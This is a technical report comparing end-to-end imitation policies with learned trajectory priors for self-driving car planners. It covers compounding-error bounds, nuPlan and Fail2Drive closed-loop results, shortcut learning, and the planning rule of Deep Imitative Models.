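# Learned trajectory distributions in self-driving cars: are they more interpretable and safer than end-to-end imitation?

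## Two ways to learn driving from recorded trips

A self-driving car's planner is the software that takes in a description of the road and decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. Engineers long wrote planners by hand, as rules and cost functions, but many now train them on recordings of human driving. There are two broad ways to do this. One is to train an end-to-end imitation policy, a network that maps sensor input directly to a steering and speed command or to a single planned trajectory. A trajectory is a timed sequence of future positions, usually covering the next 3 to 8 seconds. The other is to learn a trajectory prior, a probability distribution over the trajectories a good driver might take in the current scene, and to plan with that. The case for trajectory priors is that they make a planner's choices easier to explain, constrain and trust.

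### One left turn, two planners

In an unprotected left turn, the ego vehicle (the car that the planner steers) has to cross the oncoming lane without a green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) counts such turns among the most common and dangerous sources of intersection crashes. With a car approaching, perhaps 40 metres away, a human driver might wait, creep forward or go, and the choice can depend on subtle cues, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

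Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, built an end-to-end policy small enough to describe completely. Twenty times a second, the network takes in the last quarter-second of camera images, a top-down map of laser range-finder returns, the car's own speed and acceleration, and 25 points along the lane ahead. It puts out three numbers: throttle, brake and steering. At the mouth of our junction these might be 0, 0.3 and slightly left. An engineer can read them, and can rerun the network with the oncoming car edited out of the image to see whether the brake value drops. But nothing in the output separates braking for the oncoming car from braking for the bend, or from braking because recorded drivers usually slowed at that spot. Teng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, make the general complaint: without intermediate outputs,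 it is hard to trace an error to its cause. (Kieto's training drives contained no other traffic at all, so this particular network never learned to yield to anyone. It serves here only to show the interface.)

At the same junction, a planner with a trajectory prior can evaluate or estimate the likelihood of any candidate trajectory, which is the probability density the model assigns to it. The density might have two peaks, one for trajectories that stay behind the line for four seconds and one for trajectories that clear the junction before the oncoming car arrives, with low density in between for trajectories that creep forward. The planner picks one trajectory and passes it to a controller, which converts it into steering and throttle. The engineer can plot the candidates on a map, compare their likelihoods, measure how close each one comes to the oncoming car's predicted position, and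 see which ones the planner rejected and by what margin. This gives the engineer more to inspect, but it may not explain what the car did.

The two humps also affect the driving. Suppose that after four seconds half of the recorded drivers are 20 metres further on and the other half have not moved. A network that minimises squared error does best by predicting the mean, 10 metres, which leaves the car standing across the oncoming lane. This is the plainest argument for predicting a distribution. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) tries to remedy the problem by giving the network a turn command, which tells it that the driver wants to go left but not whether to go now. A distribution keeps the two options separate, but it still has to rank them well, and Guan and colleagues warn that generative planners can produce trajectories that look plausible but are unsafe.

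Researchers have tested left turns like this in simulation. In *Contingencies from Observations* (2021), a planner with a learned model of how cars behave together made the turns safely and efficiently, while versions that could not plan for contingencies were either overly conservative or unsafe. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a planner that searches over plans using learned predictions of how the oncoming cars will respond. It had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs, while one rival planner got stuck and another waited needlessly. Twenty runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. Both systems model the other drivers as well as the ego vehicle, so they are evidence for planning with learned distributions in general, and only indirectly for a prior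 over the ego vehicle's own trajectory.

### Input, output and use

The label "end-to-end" has become overloaded, as Guan and colleagues say. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three independent design choices as one. The first is the input, which can be raw sensor data or a list of detected objects and a map. The second is the output, which can be a single answer or a distribution over answers. The third is how the planner uses a distribution if it has one. It can execute a sample or the most probable trajectory, or it can search for a plan using a score that combines likelihood under the distribution with terms for reaching the goal and keeping clear of other cars.

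Real systems mix these. Kieto's network takes raw sensor data and gives a single answer. UrbanDriver, a learned planner often used as a baseline, also gives a single answer, but works from detected objects and a map. *DriveDPO* (2025) takes raw sensor data and uses a method from an earlier system, VADv2, to assign a probability to every trajectory in a fixed set. It then drives the most probable one. *DriveDPO* is end-to-end by any reasonable definition, and it also contains a trajectory distribution.

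Most trajectory priors also learn by imitation. Training raises the likelihood of what human drivers did in the recorded scenes, whether the model is a simple density or a diffusion model (one that turns random noise into a trajectory in repeated denoising steps). A prior therefore has the same gaps as a policy trained on the same recordings, and the two approaches differ in degree. If a planner with a prior beats an end-to-end policy, the advantage may come from receiving exact object positions instead of pixels, or from a hand-written penalty for collisions in its search, rather than from the prior.

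Software can check a single planned trajectory for collisions and for leaving the road, even without a distribution. A distribution adds alternatives to try when the first choice fails the check. Throttle and brake values are harder to check because their effect depends on the state of the vehicle.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Engineers record what drivers saw and did, and train a network to predict the driver's action from the view. The training is much like teaching a network to label photographs, except that each steering command changes the next camera image. If the policy enters the left turn 30 centimetres too wide, the camera shows a view that the recorded drivers rarely had, so the policy's next prediction is a little worse and the car drifts wider still. This is called compounding error. It is a form of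 distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use, caused here by the policy's own actions.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let a drive last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the rate at which the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then, in the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,

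J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square comes from the worst case, in which all the errors are concentrated on the first step. If a policy's error rate averages ε over T steps on the expert's path, its probability of erring on the first step can be as high as Tε, with no errors on that path afterward. If that first mistake puts the car in a state from which every step carries a penalty of 1, the expected extra penalty is Tε × T. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a 10% chance of an early mistake multiplied by 100 bad steps gives 10. A policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time can therefore incur a tenth of the maximum penalty.

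Corrective feedback can reduce this extra cost. In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and engineers retrain the network on the old and new data together. For a policy with error rate ε on its own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is around 1, and the bound for the same numbers is about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach on the learner's own states than on the expert's.

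At 20 decisions a second, 100 steps last five seconds, about the length of one left turn. A minute of driving takes 1,200 steps, for which T²ε is 1,440. This exceeds the highest possible cost, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

The quadratic growth in error is a worst case, not a forecast. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with a logarithmic loss reduces the growth from quadratic to linear if the expert is deterministic, the network can represent the expert, and the same network acts at every step. Kieto reports that a purely cloned policy, making 72,000 decisions an hour, drove for hours without a collision, although the roads were empty and no measurements were logged.

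Steering is continuous, however, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator of continuous actions can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled damps out disturbances by itself. In their simulations, diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and better still when they executed four or eight actions at a time. This supports trajectory generators even where the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, so there are no distinct behaviors to keep separate. But the researchers designed the test system to be hard, and it did not involve driving. A planner with a prior also still operates in a feedback loop, because it replans continually from states that its earlier plans brought about.

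### Why a good forecast can be a bad driver

An open-loop test compares a planner's output with a fixed recording of what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the planner's own outputs determine the situations it faces next, so only this kind of test can expose compounding error.

Most published closed-loop results come from two simulators. One is CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), an open-source simulator of artificial towns with adjustable sensors and weather. It renders camera images, so it suits policies that drive from raw sensor data.

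nuPlan, from Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, builds its simulations from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and usually hands the planner object positions and a map in place of images. Its closed-loop score, which most researchers report on a scale from 0 to 100, combines collisions, road rules, progress and comfort, and the other cars either replay their recorded motion or react to the ego vehicle.

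*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tests several planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 15 seconds each. One is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old. PDM-Open is a small network that predicts the human driver's path from the lane's centreline and the car's recent motion. PDM-Closed uses no learning and simulates 15 variations on the IDM, then picks the best. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to the later part of PDM-Closed's plan.

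| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| UrbanDriver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open was the best at predicting human driving but among the worst at driving. In one scene that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, it followed the human's lane well at first, then extrapolated its own small errors and left the road. The IDM chose a different lane from the human, which ruined its open-loop score but did not harm its driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that the IDM may have an unfair advantage when the reacting traffic uses the same formula, but it also outperforms UrbanDriver when the traffic replays recorded movements.

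In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained planners with the same network architecture on the same data, but from different random starting points. The planners had nearly equal open-loop losses but drove substantially differently in closed-loop tests.

Better open-loop measures predict closed-loop driving more closely. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results across benchmarks. Distance from the human path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop score over seven methods, too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a sample. A score that checks each four-second plan for collisions, road departures and progress had a correlation of 0.90 over eight methods. It still ranked some methods wrongly. SafeDrive, for example, came third on that score but fifth in closed-loop driving,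 which Wang and colleagues attributed to excessive caution.

### Tests for "interpretable" and "safer"

"Interpretable" is too vague to measure, but experiments can answer two questions behind it. The first is whether the quantity an engineer sees on screen determines the car's action. To test this, one changes that quantity, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the car moves differently. The later part of PDM-Hybrid's plan, in the table above, fails this test. PDM-Hybrid's learned correction changes only what comes after the first two seconds of an eight-second plan, and nuPlan's standard controller uses only those two seconds. The correction doubles the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but doesn't change the driving. An engineer could study the last six seconds of the plan, but they had no effect on the car at that moment.

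The other question is whether the quantity predicts failure. If low likelihood or a wide spread of candidate trajectories signals danger, collisions should be more frequent after such readings than after ordinary ones, and false alarms should be rare enough for the warning to be useful. This is separate from whether the quantity helps determine the car's action, and a quantity may do only one of the two. For example, a likelihood used in the planner's score affects the action but may still be high just before a crash.

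"Safer" can also mean several things, since a planner can improve in one respect and get worse in another. It can mean fewer collisions in familiar scenes like those in the training data, fewer in unfamiliar scenes where the prior is extrapolating, or fewer once someone imposes a stated constraint, such as a minimum distance from every detected vehicle. All three require closed-loop tests that measure progress as well as collisions, because a car can avoid collisions in left turns by never leaving the stop line. A fair trial of the constraint gives both planners the same rule and the same object detections, so that it compares the planners rather than measuring the effect of the rule.

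## How end-to-end policies fail in unfamiliar scenes: the Fail2Drive tests

CARLA tests usually draw on the same few scenarios and props as the planners' training data, so a good score may reflect memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much scores drop when the scene is new. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 200 routes averaging 219 metres in a large simulated town with residential, industrial and rural districts.

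### One change at a time

The routes form 100 pairs, each with a familiar route and an altered one that covers the same stretch of road with the same traffic but contains a single targeted change. For example, the altered route may replace a pedestrian stepping into the road with a pig. If a planner stops for the pedestrian but hits the pig, the road and the traffic cannot be the reason. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every planner with three random seeds and averaged the results. They forbid entrants to train on the altered scenes or the new props.

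The Fail2Drive tests include 17 new scenario classes in four categories. In the first, the car has to brake for something unfamiliar, such as an animal, a stop sign partly covered by snow or stickers, or a car that brakes hard with its brake lights off. In the second, it has to steer around something unfamiliar, such as a car parked at an odd angle or a construction site without its cones. The third category, behavioural changes, requires a manoeuvre that the training drives rarely or never contained, such as waiting when both lanes are blocked. In the fourth, robustness changes, the car should drive as it normally would despite a change in the scene, such as a construction site beside the road or a picture of a child on a bus stop.

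The success rate is the share of routes that a planner completes without any infraction. The driving score is more forgiving. It is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, which Wang and colleagues give as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A planner that hits a car and then finishes the route therefore keeps 60 points out of 100, but the run counts as a failure. Gerstenecker and colleagues also report a combined score, the harmonic mean of the two:

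combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate).

They express each fall as a percentage of the familiar result, so a drop from 80 to 60 is a fall of 25%.

### Results for seven learned planners

| Planner | Input | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Relative fall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 30.3 → 27.5 |
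| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 41.2 → 33.9 |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 52.5 → 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 72.4 → 61.5 |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 80.9 → 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | camera and laser range-finder | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 80.8 → 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 86.4 → 64.8 |
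| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | true state of the simulation | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% | 96.3 → 94.6 |

The seven learned planners lost 22.8% of their success rate on average, which is about 15 percentage points. Their driving scores fell by only 8.6%, since a crash costs part of the driving score and all of the success. PlanT 2.0, which was the best of them on familiar routes, lost the most. (It is not an end-to-end policy in the strict sense, because it takes object positions from the simulator where the other six take sensor data.)

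Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed results by category for the four planners with a combined score above 70 on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The planners' combined scores fell by an average of 53.6% on behavioural changes, 33.6% where the car had to steer around something, 7.2% where it had to brake, and about 4% on robustness changes. The planners still braked fairly well for unfamiliar things. Three of the four handled the defaced stop signs as before. SimLingo also stopped for them, but further back from the line, which the simulator counts as an infraction.

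The 53.6% figure overstates the effect of unfamiliarity alone. In several of the behavioural classes, the familiar route in the pair has no obstacle, so the car only has to follow the road. The altered route is therefore harder as well as less familiar, and even a planner with plenty of practice at blocked roads might do worse on them than on clear ones.

### The blocked road and the printed road

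In the blocked-road class, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road. The car must stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. The training drives contain only obstacles that a car can get past. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score. TransFuser++ lost 26.7%, the least of the four, but it did not stop reliably either.

A second class puts a large wall across the road, and in four cases out of five the wall shows a full-size photograph of a road. Each planner's combined score fell from around 100 to zero, which means none of the four had a run without an infraction. In one run SimLingo bent its planned path to follow the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in the picture. In another it reacted to the wall, tried to change lanes around it and crashed.

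The photograph doesn't fully explain the failures. TransFuser++ failed even though its laser range-finder measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it. PlanT 2.0, which takes in no images, also failed.

### Correct detection, wrong plan

Gerstenecker and colleagues show a run on a blocked road in which TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across its path but planned to drive at full speed and crashed into it. The network combines camera and laser data into shared features, from which it computes the driving plan and, as a side task, boxes around the objects it detects. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), TransFuser++ predicts a path and separately assigns probabilities to a few speed classes, which it can blend into one target speed. Training rewards boxes that match the true objects and speeds that match the expert's,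 but no rule compares the two, so the network can detect a car ahead and still output a high target speed.

An engineer watching the screen during that run would have seen a correct box and might have expected the car to brake. Critics of end-to-end driving ask for intermediate outputs like this box, but it did not determine the car's speed. When parked cars stood at unusual angles, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often drew the boxes at the standard angle, but TransFuser++ sometimes steered past the car despite this error.

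The speed output is also a small learned distribution. The blended speed was nearly full speed, so the distribution must have put most of its probability on the fast classes, which were wrong. A simple geometric check would have caught the error, because the planned path at the planned speed ran through the detected box.

SimLingo produces a written description as well as a plan. On routes where a group of pedestrians walked ahead in the car's lane, it collided in 87% of cases, and its text often mentioned following a car or cyclist that did not exist. The false descriptions may have contributed to the crashes or only accompanied them. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared SimLingo with and without its text on standard CARLA routes. Generating the text improved the driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

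PlanT 2.0 makes it possible to test planning separately from detection. The simulator supplies object positions, so missed detections cannot explain its failures. On CARLA's standard construction site, it had a combined score of 100. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, it scored zero. It also made wide evasive manoeuvres in response to a single mailbox on the centreline, despite ample room to pass, and to a construction site in the next lane. PlanT 2.0 apparently responded to small objects where cones usually stand, whether or not they blocked the lane. An object of a new size or kind is still an unusual input, even when its position is accurate.

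Perception does fail in other scenes. When piles of unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, TransFuser++ sometimes drew no bounding box around them, although they were plainly visible in its laser data. All four planners scored between 11 and 23 on those routes.

### Shortcut learning and causal confusion

In CARLA's construction scenario, the cones, the warning sign and the blocked lane always appear together. Changing lanes when there are cones therefore gives the same training loss as changing lanes when the lane is blocked, and the network may learn whichever rule is easier to compute. Relying on the cones would be shortcut learning, which means using a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it.

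Different planners learned different shortcuts from the same scenario. When the main warning sign was removed, TransFuser++ fell from an already low 33 to zero, while SimLingo fell from 76 to 56. In another scenario class, an ordinary car takes the ego vehicle's right of way at a junction. In CARLA's own scenarios, only emergency vehicles do this, and SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car did it.

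Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described the underlying problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the light can predict braking almost perfectly from it, without learning anything about pedestrians. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. Covering the dashboard makes the network's predictions on the recordings worse but improves its driving. They found the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games, where imitators that also received the expert's previous action performed worse than those that did not.

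The light is a consequence of braking, whereas the cones are part of the scene and stand next to the real reason for changing lanes. In both cases, more recordings of the same kind would not help, because the cue and the cause would still occur together. De Haan and his co-authors separated them by trying out candidate policies in the environment or by consulting the expert. The paired routes separate them by editing the scene, but only to diagnose the fault, not to correct it through training.

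Some failures happened simply because the training data lacked the required behaviour. No training drive shows a car waiting in front of an impassable obstacle, so the planners had not learned to wait at the blocked road. Compounding error is also unnecessary to explain this failure, because the scene is unfamiliar before the planner makes any mistake.

A trajectory prior trained on the same drives would have the same ambiguity, even though it predicts a distribution instead of a single answer. A prior that predicts a lane change from the cones gives the recorded trajectories the same likelihood as one that predicts it from the blocked lane.

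CARLA may exaggerate the problem. For example, its recent scenarios include pedestrians only where they matter to the task, so a pedestrian's presence becomes a cue, but such correlations often fail on ordinary streets. On the other hand, there are far more kinds of surprise on real roads than the 17 tested. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, and regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. The 22.8% also depends on which changes they chose to include, and is not an estimate of how often a car would fail in traffic.

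### What hand-written rules add

PDMLite-F2D, the rule-based planner in the last row of the results table, lost only 1.8% of its success rate, but it had advantages that the learned planners did not. It reads the true state of the simulation, and Gerstenecker and colleagues extended it specifically to handle the new scenarios. For a learned planner, the equivalent would be training on the test, which the benchmark forbids. Gerstenecker and colleagues built PDMLite-F2D to check that each scene has a solution and to produce demonstrations. Its high score shows that a planner with perfect information and suitable rules can drive these routes, but it is little evidence of how rules would cope with situations they were not written for.

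*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives better evidence on rules. It adds checks to existing planners without retraining them. One of these planners, SparseDriveV2, scores a large fixed set of candidate trajectories and by itself succeeds on 74.0% of familiar routes and 52.7% of altered ones. Checking each proposed trajectory against the detected scene with rules cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but average success over both kinds of route fell from 63.4% to 60.0%, because a car that rejects its only plan can only brake. With better detection and a set of recovery manoeuvres chosen by a vision-language model, success reached 83.4%, with 0.145 collisions per route. Replacing the detected scene with the true one raised success to 90.3%, so perception errors account for a good part of the failures that remain once explicit checks are in place.

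*AutoAgent0* also tests whether uncertainty predicts failure. A monitor slowed the car when, for three updates in a row, SparseDriveV2's scores were spread over many candidates or the two best candidates were nearly tied. On 80 altered routes, with one run each, success dropped from 52.5% without the monitor to 32.5% with it. In one scene, the warning did not last three updates and the car hit a pedestrian. The spread of scores was not a useful alarm in this form, though part of the drop may come from the response rather than the warning, since a car that stops needlessly and runs out of time also fails.

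*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets hand-written driving skills take over some of the steering or speed control from a learned planner. Before the developers adjusted anything for Fail2Drive, the system raised SimLingo's average success from 67.2% to 80.0%. After they revised the skills using records of Fail2Drive runs, it reached 92.0%, and 96.5% with a stronger planner. The first gain is evidence about unfamiliar scenes, but the later figures are open to the same objection as PDMLite-F2D's, because the developers had studied the scenes.

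### Do generative planners lose less?

Orion, which produces its trajectory with a generative planner attached to a language model, had the smallest relative fall in success of the seven, 11.5%. This is weak evidence that generating trajectories makes a planner more robust, because Orion failed almost half of the familiar routes, and changing a route it already fails can do little further harm. HiP-AD, SimLingo and TransFuser++ had larger falls but still succeeded more often than Orion on the altered routes. TCP, the weakest planner on familiar routes, had the smallest fall in driving score, 0.8%.

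Orion also scored lower on Fail2Drive's unaltered scenes than on earlier tests. Its driving score is 77.8 on Bench2Drive, an older set of CARLA routes, and 53.0 on the familiar half of Fail2Drive, while TransFuser++ fell only from 84.2 to 83.3. The routes differ, so this comparison is rough, but it gives little sign of a robust planner. According to Ling and colleagues, the training also differed, with Orion and HiP-AD learning from one automated expert and SimLingo and TransFuser++ from another. Nobody has tested Orion with its generative planner replaced by an ordinary one and everything else unchanged.

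BridgeDrive comes closer to such a test. It is a diffusion planner that refines rough candidate paths, and Huang and colleagues note that it uses the perception network of TFv6, the successor to TransFuser++ from *LEAD* (2025). *AutoAgent0* lists success rates of 93.3% on familiar routes and 70.7% on altered ones for TFv6, and 95.0% and 75.0% for BridgeDrive, which puts BridgeDrive 4.3 points ahead on altered routes. *Expand-and-Prune* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, 2026) measured BridgeDrive again and found 73.0% on altered routes, which cuts its lead to 2.3 points. With 100 altered routes, chance could produce either gap. The relative drops are nearly the same, at 24% for TFv6 and 21% or 23% for BridgeDrive, depending on the measurement.

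Schmidt and colleagues improved results more by changing the candidates. They gave BridgeDrive its best trajectories from the previous moment as extra starting points and dropped low-scoring candidates before the final refinement, keeping more candidates when the scores were close. Without retraining, these changes raised the success rate from 73.0% to 78.0% on altered routes and from 95.0% to 98.0% on familiar ones. A planner with a single output has no set of candidates to adjust.

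However, *BridgeGuard* (2026) describes BridgeDrive as using diffusion only to generate the path, while a separate output sets the target speed. On the blocked road and in front of the printed wall, whether the car crashes depends almost entirely on its speed. The comparison with TFv6 therefore does not show whether a planner using a prior over full trajectories, including their timing, would have stopped.

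## Planning with a learned density: Deep Imitative Models

Well before BridgeDrive, *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, 2018) described a planner that used a prior over full trajectories, including their timing. The paper also set out the argument for planning with a learned density. The final version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020.

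"Deep Imitative Models" starts from the weaknesses of two existing methods. An imitation policy can drive much like its teacher, but engineers have to choose the instructions it accepts, such as "turn left", before they train it. Model-based reinforcement learning is more flexible because the system learns how the car moves and then searches for a way to reach any destination the user names. But a model of what the car can physically do doesn't distinguish between the road and the pavement. To learn that crashes are bad, such a system usually needs examples of crashes.

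Rhinehart and colleagues proposed learning a density over expert trajectories, then searching for a trajectory that has a high density and reaches the user's goal. Expert recordings contain few or no crashes, so the model should assign a low density to trajectories that end in one, without needing crashes in the training data. They also claimed that their planner is more interpretable than policies that output only controls, because it produces an explicit plan and a score for it.

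### From noise to forty positions

The prior is a normalizing flow, a learned function that turns simple random noise into complicated data and can also run in reverse. Here it turns 40 pairs of random numbers, drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, into 40 future positions of the car. In the main experiments, the positions are a tenth of a second apart and cover four seconds. An early version of the planner looked eight seconds ahead, at five positions a second.

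Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018), in *R2P2*, designed the function to forecast where a car would go. It computes the positions one after another:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + (sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₂) + mₜ + σₜzₜ.

Here sₜ is the position at step t and zₜ is that step's pair of noise numbers. The terms before mₜ give the position the car would reach if it kept its current velocity. The correction mₜ acts like an acceleration, and σₜ is a two-by-two matrix that sets how far the noise can push the car in each direction. Neural networks compute mₜ and σₜ from the car's positions so far and a 100-by-100-metre overhead map of lidar returns. The map contains the number of returns in each half-metre cell, so it can show an oncoming car's position but not its speed.

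Suppose the car moved 50 centimetres in the last tenth of a second, the network's correction is −1 centimetre, and σₜ gives a spread of 5 centimetres in both directions. With zero noise, the car moves 49 centimetres in the next tenth of a second. A noise value of −1 along the road reduces this to 44 centimetres, which is hard braking.

The same arithmetic works backwards. Given a car that moved 44 centimetres, a program can subtract the expected 49, divide by 5 and recover the noise value of −1. This works for any trajectory, including one that the model didn't generate, as long as σₜ is invertible. The log density then follows from the recovered noise:

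log q(s) = Σₜ [log N(zₜ) − log |det σₜ|],

where N is the standard two-dimensional Gaussian density and the sum runs over the 40 steps. The first term falls as the noise needed to produce the position becomes more unusual. The second accounts for stretching, since the same probability is thinner when it covers more ground. In the example, with no sideways noise, the terms are −2.34 and +5.99, so the step contributes 3.65. That is a density of about 39 per square metre. Densities can exceed 1, unlike probabilities.

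The distribution at each step is a single bell curve, but the density over whole trajectories can have separate peaks. In the left turn from the start of the report, the first few noise values might move the car slightly forward or hold it back. The networks compute the next correction from the new position, so a car that has started to go will probably keep going, and one that has held back will probably wait.

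Training for a high density on the recorded trajectories penalises a model heavily for missing a manoeuvre the drivers made, but much less for putting density on trajectories that no sensible driver would take. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza therefore added a second term to the training objective, which penalises the model when its samples run into places that a simpler cost map, learned from the recordings, marks as obstacles. The early version of Deep Imitative Models used both terms.

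### The planning rule

To drive somewhere, the planner needs a goal as well as a prior. A conventional route planner supplies waypoints along the road, and Rhinehart and colleagues treat a waypoint as a noisy observation of where the car will be at the end of the plan. Bayes' rule then gives the probability density of a trajectory s, given the goal G and the scene φ, as proportional to the prior density of s times the likelihood of G given s. Taking logarithms, and dropping a term that is the same for every trajectory, leaves the planning equation:

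best plan = the s that maximises log q(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ).

The first part is the log prior and the second is the log goal likelihood. For a single waypoint g, the goal likelihood is a Gaussian centred on g. Its logarithm is −d²/(2ε) plus a constant, where d is the distance in metres between the end of the plan and g, and ε is a variance that the engineers choose. For several waypoints, the likelihood is an average of such Gaussians, so the plan only has to end near one of the waypoints.

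The planner searches for the maximum by gradient ascent, repeatedly making small changes to the plan that raise its total score. It changes the 80 noise numbers and recomputes the positions from them. If it moved one position directly without moving its neighbours, the car would have to jerk out and back. Changing one noise number instead alters the velocity from that step on, so all later positions shift too. Gradient ascent can stop at a local peak, so when the density has separate peaks for waiting and going, the result may depend on the starting point.

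A controller then follows the plan briefly before the planner computes a new one from the latest laser data. Only the planner uses the goal, so engineers can change it or add a penalty without retraining the prior.

Newer work uses exact likelihoods in similar ways. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* reports that flows built with transformers, the network design behind large language models, scale competitively to high-resolution images. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy* (2025) uses a flow to control a two-armed robot. The program either draws 128 candidate movements and keeps the most likely one, or improves a single candidate with ten steps of gradient ascent on its likelihood. Neither method includes a goal term, so both favour the most typical movement. A car driving to a destination needs both a likelihood term and a goal term, and its designers have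 to choose how to weight them.

### How the goal variance decides between two plans

Suppose a faulty map puts the waypoint in the oncoming lane. Plan A crosses into that lane and ends exactly at the waypoint. Its log prior is −25, because the expert almost never drove like that. Plan B stays in the car's own lane and ends 4 metres from the waypoint, with a log prior of −12. The difference of 13 makes plan B's prior density more than 400,000 times plan A's.

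| Goal variance ε | Plan A: wrong lane, no goal error | Plan B: own lane, 4 m from goal | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 − 0 = −25 | −12 − 8 = −20 | B |
| 0.25 | −25 − 0 = −25 | −12 − 32 = −44 | A |

How far the prior protects the car depends on the variance, which is set by hand. With the same scene, prior and two plans, the car stays in its lane when the variance is 1 but drives into oncoming traffic when it is 0.25. The choice flips at about 0.62. With a prior advantage of 13, plan B can miss the waypoint by up to 5.1 metres and still be chosen when the variance is 1, but by only 2.5 metres when it is 0.25, which is less than the width of most lanes.

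Rhinehart and colleagues set this variance by trial and error, separately for each of three sets of experiments. They divided it by five when the prior frequently outweighed the goal, and multiplied it by five when the goal outweighed the prior. One such step is larger than the change that flips the choice in the table.

The early version of the paper states that the method never executes transitions that are unlikely for the expert, which is too strong. The method maximises a sum, so a high value for one term can make up for a low value for the other. In the second row of the table, plan A has the highest total despite a log prior of −25. Requiring a minimum score could prevent this, and the same version mentions the option of stopping the car when no plan reaches the minimum.

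The log priors in the example are only illustrative. Over about 8,000 planning rounds in the training town, the chosen plan's log prior averaged about +104 and its log goal likelihood about −4. Rhinehart and colleagues take this to mean that the prior mostly dominates the score while the goal has a moderate influence. But the value of a log density depends on the units. If the positions are in metres, switching to centimetres would change +104 to about −264 without changing the ranking of the plans. Only differences between competing plans affect the choice, and averages over the chosen plans don't show how large those differences were.

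Later robot planners keep the adjustable balance between the prior and the task costs, and make it explicit. *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2024) raises the prior to a power, which puts a weight on its logarithm in the score, and gives each task cost its own weight. *FlowMP* (2025) uses the same objective with a different generative model. A weight written into the equation is easier to find and discuss, but someone still has to choose its value.

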